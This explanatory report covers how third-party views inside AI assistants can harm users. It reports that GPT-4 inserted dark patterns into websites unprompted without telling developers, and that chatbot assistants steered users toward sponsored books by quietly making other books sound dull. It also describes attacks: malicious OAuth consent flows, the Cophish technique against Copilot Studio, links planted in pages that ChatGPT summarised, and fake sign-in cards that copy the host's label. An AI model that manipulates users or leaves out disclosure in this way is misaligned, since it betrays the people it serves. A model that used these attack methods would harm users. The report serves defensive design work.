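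The researchers then tested account linking on 119 servers, using their own accounts. They found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. On 114 servers, anyone could anonymously register an application with any return address, including one that an attacker controls. Twelve servers accepted unregistered applications, which could let an attacker's request appear under a familiar application's name. Seventy-two servers (60.5%) did not show users where their approval would go, so even a careful user lacked the information needed to notice a problem.

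These percentages don't describe MCP servers in general. Zhou and colleagues selected the 119 from 2,428 servers that used OAuth, choosing ones that they could test fully and that let applications register themselves. They had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be better protected. They also assumed that the servers were honest and the attacker was an outsider, so the study doesn't measure how often server operators misuse account linking. They didn't test whether users read the approval page, so a server could pass by showing the return address even if users ignored it.

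The most common flaw may become rarer. The July 2026 MCP revision deprecated self-registration in favour of a method in which an application publishes its identity at a web address, according to the login-software company WorkOS (2026). The approval page can then check that identity, which is better than relying on a self-chosen name, but servers that still allow self-registration don't benefit.

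### What passkeys can and cannot stop

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private one. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge. The user confirms with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The website then checks the signature against the public key.

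The device ties each passkey to the web domain where the user created it, and the browser identifies the site requesting a signature. A page on another domain can't obtain a signature for the real site, even if it looks identical. The user doesn't have to spot the difference because the browser compares the domains.

A passkey protects the user from a false sign-in form in a view, provided that the host serves the view from a different domain than its own site. She never sees the private key, so she can't type it into the form. The protection disappears if her account still accepts a password or an emailed code, because a thief can ask for that instead. A passkey for her assistant account also doesn't stop her from typing a card number into a dishonest hotel form.

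Passkeys don't stop a user from approving the wrong application. The account-linking page is on the provider's real site, so her passkey works and proves to Google that she owns the account. The thief wants her to sign in, because only the owner can grant the permissions. After she clicks "Allow", the thief's application uses its own access token and doesn't need her passkey. A provider could ask for the passkey again before granting risky permissions, but that would only confirm her identity again.

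### Incidents so far

There appears to be no published case of a third-party server using a form, view or account-linking request inside an AI assistant to steal from real users. The nearest examples are demonstrations and attacks that used other features.

Datadog Security Labs' *Cophish* (2025) comes closest to account-linking theft. It shows how someone could misuse Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chat agents. An agent's builder can make its built-in "Login" button lead to a permission request for a malicious application. The agent can then pass the resulting access token to an attacker. The link looks safe because the agent is hosted on a Microsoft domain. Microsoft confirmed that the technique works through social engineering and said it would address the problem, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*.

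ChatGPT had a related weakness that did not require a connected server. The Hacker News (2026) reported that when ChatGPT summarised a web page, links planted in the page could appear as live links in its reply. Permiso Security, which disclosed the flaw, described a hypothetical phishing attack. The user would see such a link in the assistant's own answer, without a form, a server's name or a request for consent.

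Real thieves have used AI assistants' names more than their interfaces, for example in imitation login windows and a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6".

The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that none have happened. Third-party interfaces have been common in assistants for about a year, and a user who finds a strange charge on her card rarely learns which page leaked the number.

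## How a working app can steer its users

A genuine hotel company can still use dark patterns, such as adding breakfast to the bill without telling the guest. Researchers have studied such designs on shopping sites and privacy screens for more than a decade, and have good evidence that the designs are common and that some work very well. Very little of that evidence comes from inside AI assistants, where the same designs may work differently.

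### Six dark patterns on one hotel card

Academics and regulators have drawn up many overlapping lists of dark patterns, often with different names for the same trick. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merges ten of these lists into one scheme of 65 types, arranged on three levels.

The top level has five strategies that can appear in any medium. Sneaking hides or delays information the user would object to. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. Interface interference uses the layout to favour some options over others. Forced action makes the user do something extra before she can continue. Social engineering exploits her biases and her wish to do what others do. The lower levels describe narrower approaches and specific on-screen tricks, many of which come from online shops.

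The table shows how six common patterns might appear when a user asks for a room in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night, and the strategy under which Gray and colleagues classify each one.

| Pattern | Strategy | On the hotel card |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs | Sneaking | A room costs 145 euros a night until the last step, when a nightly charge of 20 euros takes it past her limit |
| Disguised advertising | Sneaking | The hotel that pays the highest commission comes first, under the heading "Best match" |
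| Preselected options | Interface interference | The box for breakfast is already ticked |
| Obstructed refusal | Obstruction | Accepting travel insurance takes one click, and refusing it takes three screens |
| False urgency | Social engineering | "Price held for 4:59", on a clock that starts again when it reaches zero |
| Nagging | Forced action | The loyalty scheme reappears after every search, although she has refused it twice |

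These patterns can reinforce each other. A user who is watching a clock run down has less time to notice the breakfast.

The categories are less distinct than they look in the table. Gray's earlier scheme, from 2018, listed nagging as a separate strategy, and a user who can dismiss the loyalty offer isn't strictly forced to do anything. The ticked box could count as sneaking if it raises the total somewhere the user can't see.

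### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Hotels are entitled to persuade people with flattering photographs, praise for the view and discounts, and hardly anyone would call that a dark pattern. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that when online shops show several pictures of a product or offer a generous returns policy, they may encourage impulse buying but don't fundamentally subvert the buyer's decision.

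Experts disagree about what subverts it. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed 20 papers along with laws and regulators' documents. According to a summary in *Dark Haptics* (2025), the review found no consistent definition of dark patterns, only a set of related concerns about what makes them wrong.

One disagreement is about whether the designer's intent matters. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse users, make it hard for them to express their preferences, or manipulate them. Gray and colleagues include a design that impairs the user's choice, whatever the designer intended. Suppose the hotel company tests two versions of its card and keeps the one that sells more breakfasts. That version may sell more because guests overlook the ticked box, even if nobody at the company knows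 it. A definition that requires knowledge might not cover this card, though it affects guests just as it would if someone had planned it. Requiring knowledge does protect a developer who has only made a clumsy form. But outsiders can rarely see what a designer knew, and a card's effect seems the better test of whether it should stay on the screen.

Another disagreement is about whether a dark pattern has to deceive anyone. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) distinguishes patterns that deceive from patterns that manipulate, and uses the term "gray patterns" for designs in the uncertain area around them. Some widely recognised patterns are completely open, so a definition that required deception would exclude them. In confirmshaming, for example, a button that reads "No thanks, I like paying full price" is meant to shame the user out of refusing,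 and she can see that. A card that won't show prices until she creates an account is just as open.

Truthful pressure is harder to classify. Mathur and colleagues counted every countdown timer as a dark pattern, even when the offer did expire, because timers create urgency that some users don't recognise as a sales technique. Gray and colleagues count only timers that are fake, disappear or reset. Their definition seems fairer to a hotel that can hold a room for only ten minutes, since the guest would want to know that. But it would also let a company choose ten minutes rather than an hour to make people hurry.

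The number of trick questions depends on how they are defined. Mathur and colleagues found nine, such as a sentence announcing marketing emails followed by a box that the user has to tick to avoid them. They also found 23 plainer opt-out boxes, which they considered worrying but not tricks. Under Gray's 2018 scheme, these would also count as trick questions, making the total 32.

### How common they are on shopping sites

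The crawl by Mathur and colleagues remains a useful guide to how common dark patterns are because it did not rely on examples sent in by annoyed users. They built a program that behaved like a shopper on 11,286 English-language shopping sites. It opened about 53,000 product pages, chose options such as size and colour, put products in the cart and tried to reach the checkout. It saved the text from each step and sorted similar pieces into 10,277 groups. The researchers then searched the groups for dark patterns and visited the sites to check their findings.

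They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those checked. More popular sites were more likely to have them. Messages about low stock were the most common (632 cases), followed by countdown timers (393) and notices about other shoppers, such as "35 people added this item to cart" (313). There were 169 cases of confirmshaming and 67 in which the site preselected or pushed a more expensive product. The program found only seven sites that added products to the cart without consent and five with hidden costs.

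The researchers revisited sites every four hours for five days to find out which messages were false. Of the 393 timers, 157 (about 40%) either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer stayed open. The researchers also confirmed 17 false low-stock messages and 29 false notices about other shoppers. These last two counts are probably too low, because the researchers excluded stock numbers that never changed and notices that came from the shop's own server, where they couldn't see how the shop had produced them.

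The 11% is also a minimum. The program analysed only text, so it could miss a pale "decline" button next to a bright "accept" one, and it looked only at product, cart and checkout pages. In a test, it reached the checkout from 66 of 100 product pages, which might help explain why it found so few hidden costs. But the total includes timers and stock messages that may have been true. The list of sites dates from 2018 and covers shops rather than hotel-booking services, so the percentage can't be applied to cards in an assistant.

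Companies can also get ready-made dark patterns from outside suppliers. In their crawl, Mathur and colleagues identified 22 such suppliers, two of which openly advertised features that made deceptive messages possible. Eight of the 17 shops with false stock figures generated them with outside code, including popular add-ons for shops that use the e-commerce platform Shopify. A small hotel could install similar code in its card and might not know that the "two rooms left" message was unrelated to how many rooms it had available.

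### How much they change what people do

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran the first experiments to show that dark patterns work, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. They offered participants an identity-theft protection service and falsely led them to believe that their own money was at stake. People who saw mild dark patterns were about twice as likely to sign up as those who saw a neutral offer, and people who saw aggressive ones were about four times as likely. The result for mild patterns is probably more relevant to assistants, because a company that wants to stay in a host's directory has good reason to avoid aggressive ones.

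Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra later tested whether people gave in just because they didn't care very much. They asked more than 1,700 people, a sample that matched the US adult population, to sign up for a realistic but fake streaming service and make six privacy choices. They told half of them to choose the most private option every time. Some participants then encountered a dark pattern: repeated requests to reconsider, less visible information, defaults that gave away more data, or extra clicks for people who wanted privacy. According to the Law School, the patterns led people to give up more privacy, even when they had been told to protect it. Those participants knew which option they were supposed to choose, so indifference can't fully explain the result.

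Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible, while the streaming experiment found effects at every level of education and among rich and poor, young and old. Both findings can be true, since a design can affect everyone and still affect some people more. A host that protected only groups it considered vulnerable would therefore fail to protect many of the people these designs affect.

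Results for individual patterns are more mixed. Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Dark patterns in online shopping*, tested several in a hypothetical shop with a single product, and every one made people more inclined to buy on impulse. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, found less uniform results on real websites. They gave 29 participants tasks on 55 live consumer sites and used code to insert dark patterns as the participants browsed. Most participants did not notice that the researchers had added anything.

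In that experiment, people avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided confirmshaming, fake signs of popularity, forced actions and misleading visual emphasis more than 85% of the time. Some of the best-known patterns therefore had little effect, though a sample of 29 is small. Guo and colleagues recorded whether someone took the unwanted action, while Sin and colleagues measured an inclination to buy, which a fake review can strengthen a little. A person with a set task may also care less about what is popular than someone who is browsing.

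If the results carry over to the hotel card, the ticked breakfast box should worry a host more than a rudely worded "No thanks" button, because the box works best when the guest doesn't notice the choice, while the button at least draws attention to it.

### What an assistant changes

None of these experiments tested a dark pattern on a third-party card inside an AI assistant. There are reasons to expect stronger effects there and at least one reason to expect weaker ones, but so far these expectations are mostly inferred from how the cards work and from research on chatbots.

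A company can learn more about what a user wants through an assistant than through its own website. A hotel website usually receives a city, dates and a number of guests. In a conversation, the user might also mention that 150 euros is her limit, that she has to be near a particular hospital and that she is exhausted from looking. The model passes the hotel company whatever details the tool has fields for, and the company chooses those fields. The company could use the details to find her a quiet room close to the hospital, but it could also price that room at 149 euros and show a countdown clock only to people who seem to be in a hurry.

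This fits the category that Gray and colleagues call personalization, the use of personal data to shape what someone sees in ways that manipulate her goals and hide alternatives. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which chatbots could be more persuasive when they had information about the person they were talking to. That research concerns the chatbot's words, so a card that rearranges its buttons for each guest might have a larger effect or none.

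The card also appears directly below advice from an assistant the user has chosen to rely on. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI scripted to use manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Participants could flag anything that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Those without a protective tool followed 71.7% of the recommendations the AI steered them towards. People who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to comply, though the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

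These figures show that people rarely object to steering in a chat, but they don't show how much difference the steering made. Every group received manipulative recommendations, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have followed neutral ones. The steering also came from the AI's own text. It is reasonable to guess that trust in the assistant extends to a hotel company's card underneath, but the experiment did not test this.

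Users also see fewer alternatives. A booking site may list dozens of hotels, and a user who dislikes them can open a competitor's site in another tab. A card in a chat may have room for only three, all from a company that the model picked. Gray and colleagues count it as obstruction when an interface prevents people from comparing prices, for example by leaving out information they need. A small card can have much the same effect even if no one intends it. The order of the hotels also matters more, because the fourth may not appear at all.

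But the assistant might make comparison easier. Asking it to check another company's prices or work out the full cost with breakfast and fees takes less effort than opening ten tabs. This helps only if the user thinks to ask and the server has sent the model the same details the card shows.

Asking the assistant to operate the interface for her isn't a reliable solution either. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six AI agents that operate websites on 16 types of dark pattern. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and they tended to put finishing the task first even when they recognised it. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreed to personalised advertising because it wrongly concluded that it had to do so to complete a subscription. Human supervision helped, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload increased.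 The five agents that Guo and colleagues tested had particular trouble with preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, as did the human participants. Newer agents may be more careful, but a user can't assume that an agent will untick the breakfast box unless she has told it she doesn't want breakfast.

### Dark patterns that a model writes unprompted

Guo and colleagues describe a study by Krauß and colleagues in which GPT-4 consistently put dark patterns into websites. The developers had not requested them and received no warning from the model.

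GPT-4 is several generations old, so this finding doesn't show how often current models do the same. Newer models might leave such patterns out or produce versions that are harder to spot. Guo and colleagues used this tendency deliberately, having language models generate the dark patterns they inserted into real websites. Their participants found the results highly realistic, which suggests that users couldn't rely on a model-written pattern looking out of place.

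Under definitions that require a designer to knowingly mislead, a false clock that a model added and nobody checked might not count as a dark pattern, but Gray and colleagues' definition would include it. The developer is still best placed to remove the clock, but only if she tests what happens when it reaches zero, and she has little reason to do that when the card looks finished.

Model-written cards could also make it harder to measure how common dark patterns are. Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns by grouping similar wording from thousands of pages, and identified false timers by revisiting the same sites. If a model writes a new card for each guest, the wording may vary and researchers may have no fixed card to revisit. They would then need records of what individual users saw, which the host or the hotel company may have but an outside crawler does not.

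## What browser security indicators teach about labelling the source

A false "session expired" card or a hotel labelled "Recommended for you" is more effective when the user thinks it comes from the assistant. The obvious remedy is an attribution label, which the host adds to show which company supplied a view. The label protects users only if they notice it, understand it and can tell it from a fake. Much of the evidence on whether people do so comes from web browsers, which have displayed security indicators such as the padlock since the 1990s.

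### Judging a site by its page

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 university students and staff a series of websites and asked them which were fake. The participants knew that some were, so they were probably more careful than people at home, but they still got about 40% of their answers wrong.

Five of the 22 participants judged the sites only by what was on the page, such as logos, layout and working links, and never looked at the address bar. They got the five lowest scores. The most successful fake was a copy of a bank's home page at "bankofthevvest.com", with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 people, including a customer of the bank who had expert knowledge of security. Those 20 were more confident in their answer (4.2 out of 5 on average) than the two who spotted the fake (3.0).

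The same habit also hurt honest companies. About three-quarters of the participants thought a real page from the stockbroker E*Trade was fake. The page had a plain design for mobile users, and its address belonged to another company. A small hotel that buys its booking card from a software supplier could have the same problem, because an accurate label might show a name the guest has never heard of.

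Browsers and public awareness improved over the next nine years, but people's judgement apparently improved little. Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015), in *Why phishing still works*, ran a similar test with eye tracking. Participants detected only 53% of the phishing sites, although they too knew to look for fakes.

### Signs that go missing

A browser's padlock or "https" is supposed to protect people partly because a careful user should stop when it is missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people do stop. They asked 67 customers of one bank to carry out routine tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of their last statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and the rest played a role with a test account. Over three logins, the researchers made the page look less and less safe.

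The researchers removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser before the first of these logins. All 63 people whose behaviour they could confirm entered their passwords.

They then removed the picture that each customer had chosen, which the bank normally displayed above the password box to show that the page was genuine. In its place they put a notice, with "maintenance" misspelled, saying that the bank was upgrading the feature. An attacker who can remove a security indicator can usually also add a false explanation for its absence. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without their picture, but 58 of 60 logged in anyway, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts.

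At the last login, a full-page warning replaced the password page. Of the 57 people, 30 continued, including only 8 of the 22 with their own money at stake. Everyone went through the three logins in the same order, and some may have become suspicious by the last one, so the experiment can't show exactly how much better the warning worked than the missing picture. It does show that many people who ignored a missing sign would stop for a message they couldn't overlook.

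### Browser windows drawn inside a page

The false card in an assistant resembles a trick that Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) tested in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*. They built web pages containing a fake browser window, with its own address bar and padlock, that appeared to show the real site of PayPal or a bank. Users could click the padlock to read a false certificate and drag the window within the page.

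Each of 27 people judged 12 sites, and 63% accepted the imitation window as genuine. The same share accepted it when its colour didn't match the computer's other windows. Most participants found the wrong colour hard to see even after the researchers pointed it out. This suggests that a slightly different background may not be enough for hosts to separate outside cards from the assistant's own messages.

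Only three people rejected all the imitation windows they saw. Two of them had tried a browser function that the imitation lacked, and the third distrusted every pop-up window.

The study also tested a new indicator in Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7, which turned the address bar green and showed the verified name of the company behind the site. The indicator did not help people detect the fakes. One group first read Microsoft's help page about the browser's security features, and they accepted more of the imitation windows than people who never saw the green bar. The researchers think this happened because the page also described phishing warnings, so readers took the lack of a warning as a sign that a site was safe. Each group had only about nine people, but the explanation is plausible, and a host that advertises its checks on outside companies could create the same false confidence.

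An employee of VeriSign, which sold such certificates, objected that the trick exploited Internet Explorer's design and did not discredit verified names. He also doubted that he could mistake a browser inside a browser for a real one. In a reply on the same mailing list, Staikos (2007) argued that unless users investigated the window closely, only a customisable interface had any chance of resisting the trick. The VeriSign employee's objection is partly fair, since a better design might make a verified name more useful. But a page can draw a copy of whatever the browser shows on screen, including the name.

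### Company names in the address bar

By 2019, several browsers showed a verified company name next to the address of some sites, for example "PayPal, Inc. [US]". This is probably the closest precedent for an attribution label. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues worked at Google and could change its Chrome browser, so their paper, *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), studied these names on a larger scale than earlier researchers could.

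For two weeks, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of its users, and the researchers compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser. Those who couldn't see the name submitted forms at almost the same rate (43.49% of visits, compared with 43.45%) and were just as willing to let the browser fill in their card details, though they should have been more cautious if people relied on the name. The researchers found no significant difference in how long people stayed or how often they left. Visits to one of the 20 most popular sites with such names fell slightly.

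People who saw the name clicked to open the browser's site information panel on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02% for people who didn't see it, but few then did anything in the panel. They may have been curious, or they may have clicked a large target by accident.

This experiment hid a correct name on genuine sites. A thief's card in an assistant would more likely carry a name that doesn't fit the request, which might be easier to notice. The researchers' surveys are closer to that case. In one, 1,242 people in the United States and the United Kingdom saw a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, some with the wrong country after the company's name. No more than 8% of any group mentioned it. One person wrote that they had never noticed "the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit".

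In another survey, 1,180 people saw a copy of Google's login page at an address that ended in "tinyurl.com", a different company's domain. When asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, some of which emphasised the real domain with colour or spacing, but none significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in. The address also contained "accounts.google.com", so people who glanced at it could see the name they expected.

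Even users who read the name may be misled by it. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", a name that browsers would have displayed in the place reserved for trustworthy information. Another researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments company of that name. Both names were legally accurate. The finance site Mint had the opposite problem, since its certificate named its owner, Intuit, which many of its customers may not have recognised.

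### Why Chrome dropped the padlock

A padlock means that the connection to a site is encrypted, so outsiders can't read or alter data sent over it, but not that the site is honest. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, showed 1,880 US Chrome users an unfamiliar online shop and later asked what the padlock meant. Only 11% thought it meant just a secure connection. Another 59% thought it meant a secure connection and something more, such as that the site was safe for entering data, and 30% thought it meant only other kinds of protection.

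The survey also suggests that a small sign can matter. With the padlock present, 74% of participants said they would probably continue their order, compared with 50% when the researchers removed it. Almost all the difference was among people who mentioned the padlock in their answers. Those who didn't mention it were about as willing to order with it (63%) as without it (61%).

In the bank experiment, by contrast, everyone typed a password even though the padlock was missing. Both results make sense if some people use a sign when asked to assess a site but forget about it when they have something else to do. The survey had asked people to judge whether the shop was trustworthy before they answered, while the bank's customers were busy finding a statement. The survey respondents also had nothing to lose by saying they would cancel an order.

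The padlock often gave people who noticed it more reassurance than it could justify. Google announced its removal in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). By then, nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections and so displayed the padlock too, according to passages quoted by 9to5Google. Google replaced it with a picture of two sliders, the usual symbol for settings. Helme (2023), a security researcher, quotes Google's view that the new icon "does not imply 'trustworthy'". Chrome adopted the icon on desktop computers in September 2023 but kept its warnings about unencrypted connections, as HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* (2023) explains, so in effect Google now marked only the dangerous case instead of the normal one as well.

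### Warnings that interrupt

However, people often obey a browser warning that fills the page. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Users continued past 9% to 23% of the warnings about phishing and malicious software, depending on the browser and the type of warning. These were people at home and at work, with no researcher watching and their own data at risk.

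The design of the warning mattered too. Browsers also show a warning when they can't confirm a site's identity, often because the site's owner has made a harmless mistake. Users continued past 33% of these warnings in Firefox but 70.2% in Chrome. Firefox required three clicks to continue and then remembered the decision, while Chrome required one click and repeated the warning at the next visit. The comparison doesn't show how much either feature contributed, and the two browsers' users may also have differed.

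Egelman and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in a laboratory experiment, which Akhawe and Felt summarise. They sent imitation phishing emails to 60 people who thought they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Internet Explorer had one warning that interrupted people and another that appeared without interrupting them. Phishing succeeded against 45% of the people who saw the interrupting warning and 90% of those who saw the other. It succeeded against none of the people who saw Firefox's warning, which also interrupted them.

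An interruption blocks the task, so the user has to deal with it before she can go on, whereas she can finish a booking without reading a label. It appears only when the browser detects something suspicious, and it recommends a safe way out. With a label, she has to remember to check it and work out for herself what to do if it looks wrong.

This depends on the software interrupting at the right times. Firefox and Chrome relied on a list of dangerous sites that Google maintained, and the list was almost always right. A host has no equally reliable list of deceptive cards, and as the hotel example showed, its technical checks can't distinguish a false sign-in message from a booking form. If it interrupted people before every outside card, they would soon stop reading the warnings. Akhawe and Felt found signs that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often.

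In narrower cases, a host could have good evidence. Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings when, for example, a site's address looks suspiciously like a popular site's address. The equivalent in an assistant would be a server whose name resembles the host's, or a card that asks for the user's assistant password, which no outside company needs.

### How assistants mark outside cards

The name and icon that ChatGPT shows above a view label its source, as does the title bar described in the MCP Apps design guidelines, but the specification doesn't prescribe a common label. A user who moves between ChatGPT, Claude and Visual Studio Code therefore can't rely on finding the same label in the same place, as she could with a browser's address bar.

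She also needs the label more than a browser user does, because an address bar can't show her who supplied a card, and the desktop and phone versions of assistants have no address bar. The table shows how the findings from browsers apply to the marks a host can use.

| Mark | Will she notice it? | Can a view copy it? | How might she misread it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app's name | Perhaps not, if it is small text above a card she wants to read | Yes, by drawing another name inside the frame | As a sign that the host has checked the company |
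| An icon | More easily than text | Yes | As the logo of a company she already trusts |
| A border | Perhaps not, and some views have none | Yes | As decoration |
| A place below the assistant's reply | It is part of the ordinary layout | It doesn't need to, because the host puts it there | As part of the assistant's answer |

Attribution labels have one advantage over the padlock. On the web, the padlock appeared on the real bank's site and was often missing from the fake, so people had to notice its absence. In an assistant, a false sign-in card would carry an outside company's name, while a real sign-in request from the host would not. The thief can't remove that name if the host draws it, and people generally notice something present more easily than something missing.

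But the hotel's name also appears above every harmless card it supplies, so seeing it is no reason for alarm. The user has to notice that a hotel company's name doesn't belong above a request for her assistant password. The people who identified a "tinyurl.com" page as Google failed at a similar comparison. She is focused on finding a room in Lisbon, and the card seems to offer a way to get back to her search.

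Icons may do more harm than good if companies supply them. One participant in the study by Dhamija and colleagues thought that the small icons websites place in the address bar proved the sites were genuine because the icons "cannot be copied", although any site can choose its own. A thief might choose a padlock, a tick or something close to the assistant's logo, and the host would then display it where users expect to find the host's own information.

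A label can also lend a company credibility. Experience with the padlock suggests that people may read "HotelFinder, in ChatGPT" as a promise that OpenAI stands behind the card, including its prices and the claim that two rooms are left, when the label only identifies the supplier. Adding words such as "ChatGPT did not write this" would make that clearer to people who read them, but probably only a minority would. A label may not put the average user on guard, but it is still useful to someone who is already suspicious and to anyone who later has to establish which company supplied a card.

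### A place on the screen that views can't reach

A label is of little use if the company it describes can alter it. The host should therefore put it in a trusted area, a part of the screen that only the host can draw on. The sandboxed frame already makes this possible, since a view can't cover a name that the host puts above the frame. If the host instead let the company draw the label inside the view, a thief could write "ChatGPT" there.

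A thief who can't change the host's label can still copy it. Suppose the host draws "HotelFinder" above a borderless view. The thief can make the view show one hotel, some blank space, and then what looks like a new message from the assistant asking the user to sign in. The real label is intact, but it now seems to apply only to the hotel. This is the same trick as the imitation browser window, but it should be easier to build because the thief has to draw only a message and perhaps a second label.

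The address bar partly solves this problem because it is outside the page, at the top of the window, and stays there when the user scrolls. A label in a chat usually sits between messages and scrolls away with them, so it can be out of sight while part of a tall view is still on the screen. The host could keep the name visible at the top of the window, or beside the message box, for as long as any part of the view is on the screen. It could also draw a line down the whole side of the view to show that the false message is inside the hotel's card. A fixed position isn't enough by itself, though, since the people who accepted imitation windows had a real address bar in front of them.

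The host could also mark its own messages and sign-in requests with a picture the user has chosen. A view can't read the host's page, so it couldn't find out which picture to copy. Jackson and colleagues thought a personal icon near the address bar might work better than a personal colour scheme, because few people had noticed the wrong colour. Colours have a further weakness in an assistant, because a host that lets views match the chat sends them its colours.

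A personal picture makes the copy harder to produce but doesn't make people look for the original. The bank's customers had also chosen pictures, and nearly all of them logged in without seeing theirs. The picture would probably help most if the user had to respond to it, for example by selecting it before she signed in. A thief could still leave out that step and hope she didn't notice.

The label could also move to where the user is looking. A host can detect when she clicks into a frame, even though it can't see what she types there. It could then enlarge the company's name and place it next to the view, with a message such as "You are typing to HotelFinder". The label wouldn't interrupt her, and people who fill in many forms would get used to it, but it would appear just before she gave something away, when it is most likely to help. Hosts would need to test this on people who are trying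 to book a room and don't know the test is about security, since participants who are looking for fakes do better than ordinary users.

### Full screen and small screens

Full-screen display can remove the trusted area altogether, because the specification makes it optional for a host to reserve part of the window for itself. If the host reserves none, the thief's false conversation can include a label that attributes the sign-in request to OpenAI, and even a user who knows where to look for the label will see what she expects.

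The simplest protection is a strip along one edge that the host always controls, with the company's name and a button that returns to the conversation. The strip has to stay in place while the user scrolls and types. A view could draw a second strip directly below it, but a suspicious user can press the real button, which shrinks the view back into its card, along with any false conversation it contains. The attacker can't prevent this. Jackson and colleagues point out a similar limit on imitation browser windows, which users couldn't maximise or drag outside the page. Very few people will try such a test unless they already have doubts.

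It is harder to make room for the strip on a phone. Amrutkar, Traynor and van Oorschot examined mobile browsers and found that the smaller screen significantly changed how browsers used security indicators and made them less consistent. An assistant's designers also have less space to work with on a phone, where a strip that is hardly noticeable on a laptop takes space from a hotel's map. But the strip may also matter more there, because a floating view may fill the whole screen, and the strip could then be the only thing on it that the company didn't draw.

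## Whether "Sponsored" labels and warnings change decisions

An attribution label can show the user that HotelFinder supplied a card. To learn that the first hotel on the card paid for its place, she needs a disclosure label, such as "Sponsored", which marks content as paid for or meant to persuade. Online shops already use these labels, and a host could easily add them to a chat. In recent experiments with chatbots, however, labels often made little difference to what people chose. More specific disclosures and well-timed warnings have worked better, but only in a few studies.

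### Sponsored books in a chat

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 books and picked one to receive afterwards. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to a shopping assistant that displayed its suggestions as a row of cards. The assistant ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

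| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, the model persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, the model persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
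| Chat, the model persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person said were promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias received a score of zero.

The warning and labels together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. But persuasion had raised the rate of sponsored choices by 34 points over neutral chat, and even a 15-point reduction would undo less than half of that increase. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

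The labels helped people notice the promotion, but 60% of those who were warned and saw the labels still reported no bias. Some may not have thought of open advertising as "bias", the word in the survey question. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but didn't connect the sponsorship with how the chatbot argued for those books.

A later step in the experiment supports this explanation. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they made that choice again after the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and named the sponsored books. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the labelled group, almost the same as in the unlabelled group. If the labels had already made the persuasion clear, this disclosure should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group.

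The models also did much of their persuading in unlabeled text. They added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them briefly and blandly, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. Still, readers can't tell from a "Sponsored" label on one book that the model has deliberately made another sound dull.

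### What this means for outside cards

The assistant did the persuading in this experiment, so the 61.2% doesn't show what a third-party view could achieve. Merely placing sponsored books first in the chat had no statistically significant advantage over placing them first on the search page, so a hotel company that controlled only the order of hotels on its card might gain little. But participants could see all five suggestions, whereas a company can leave the cheaper hotels off its card.

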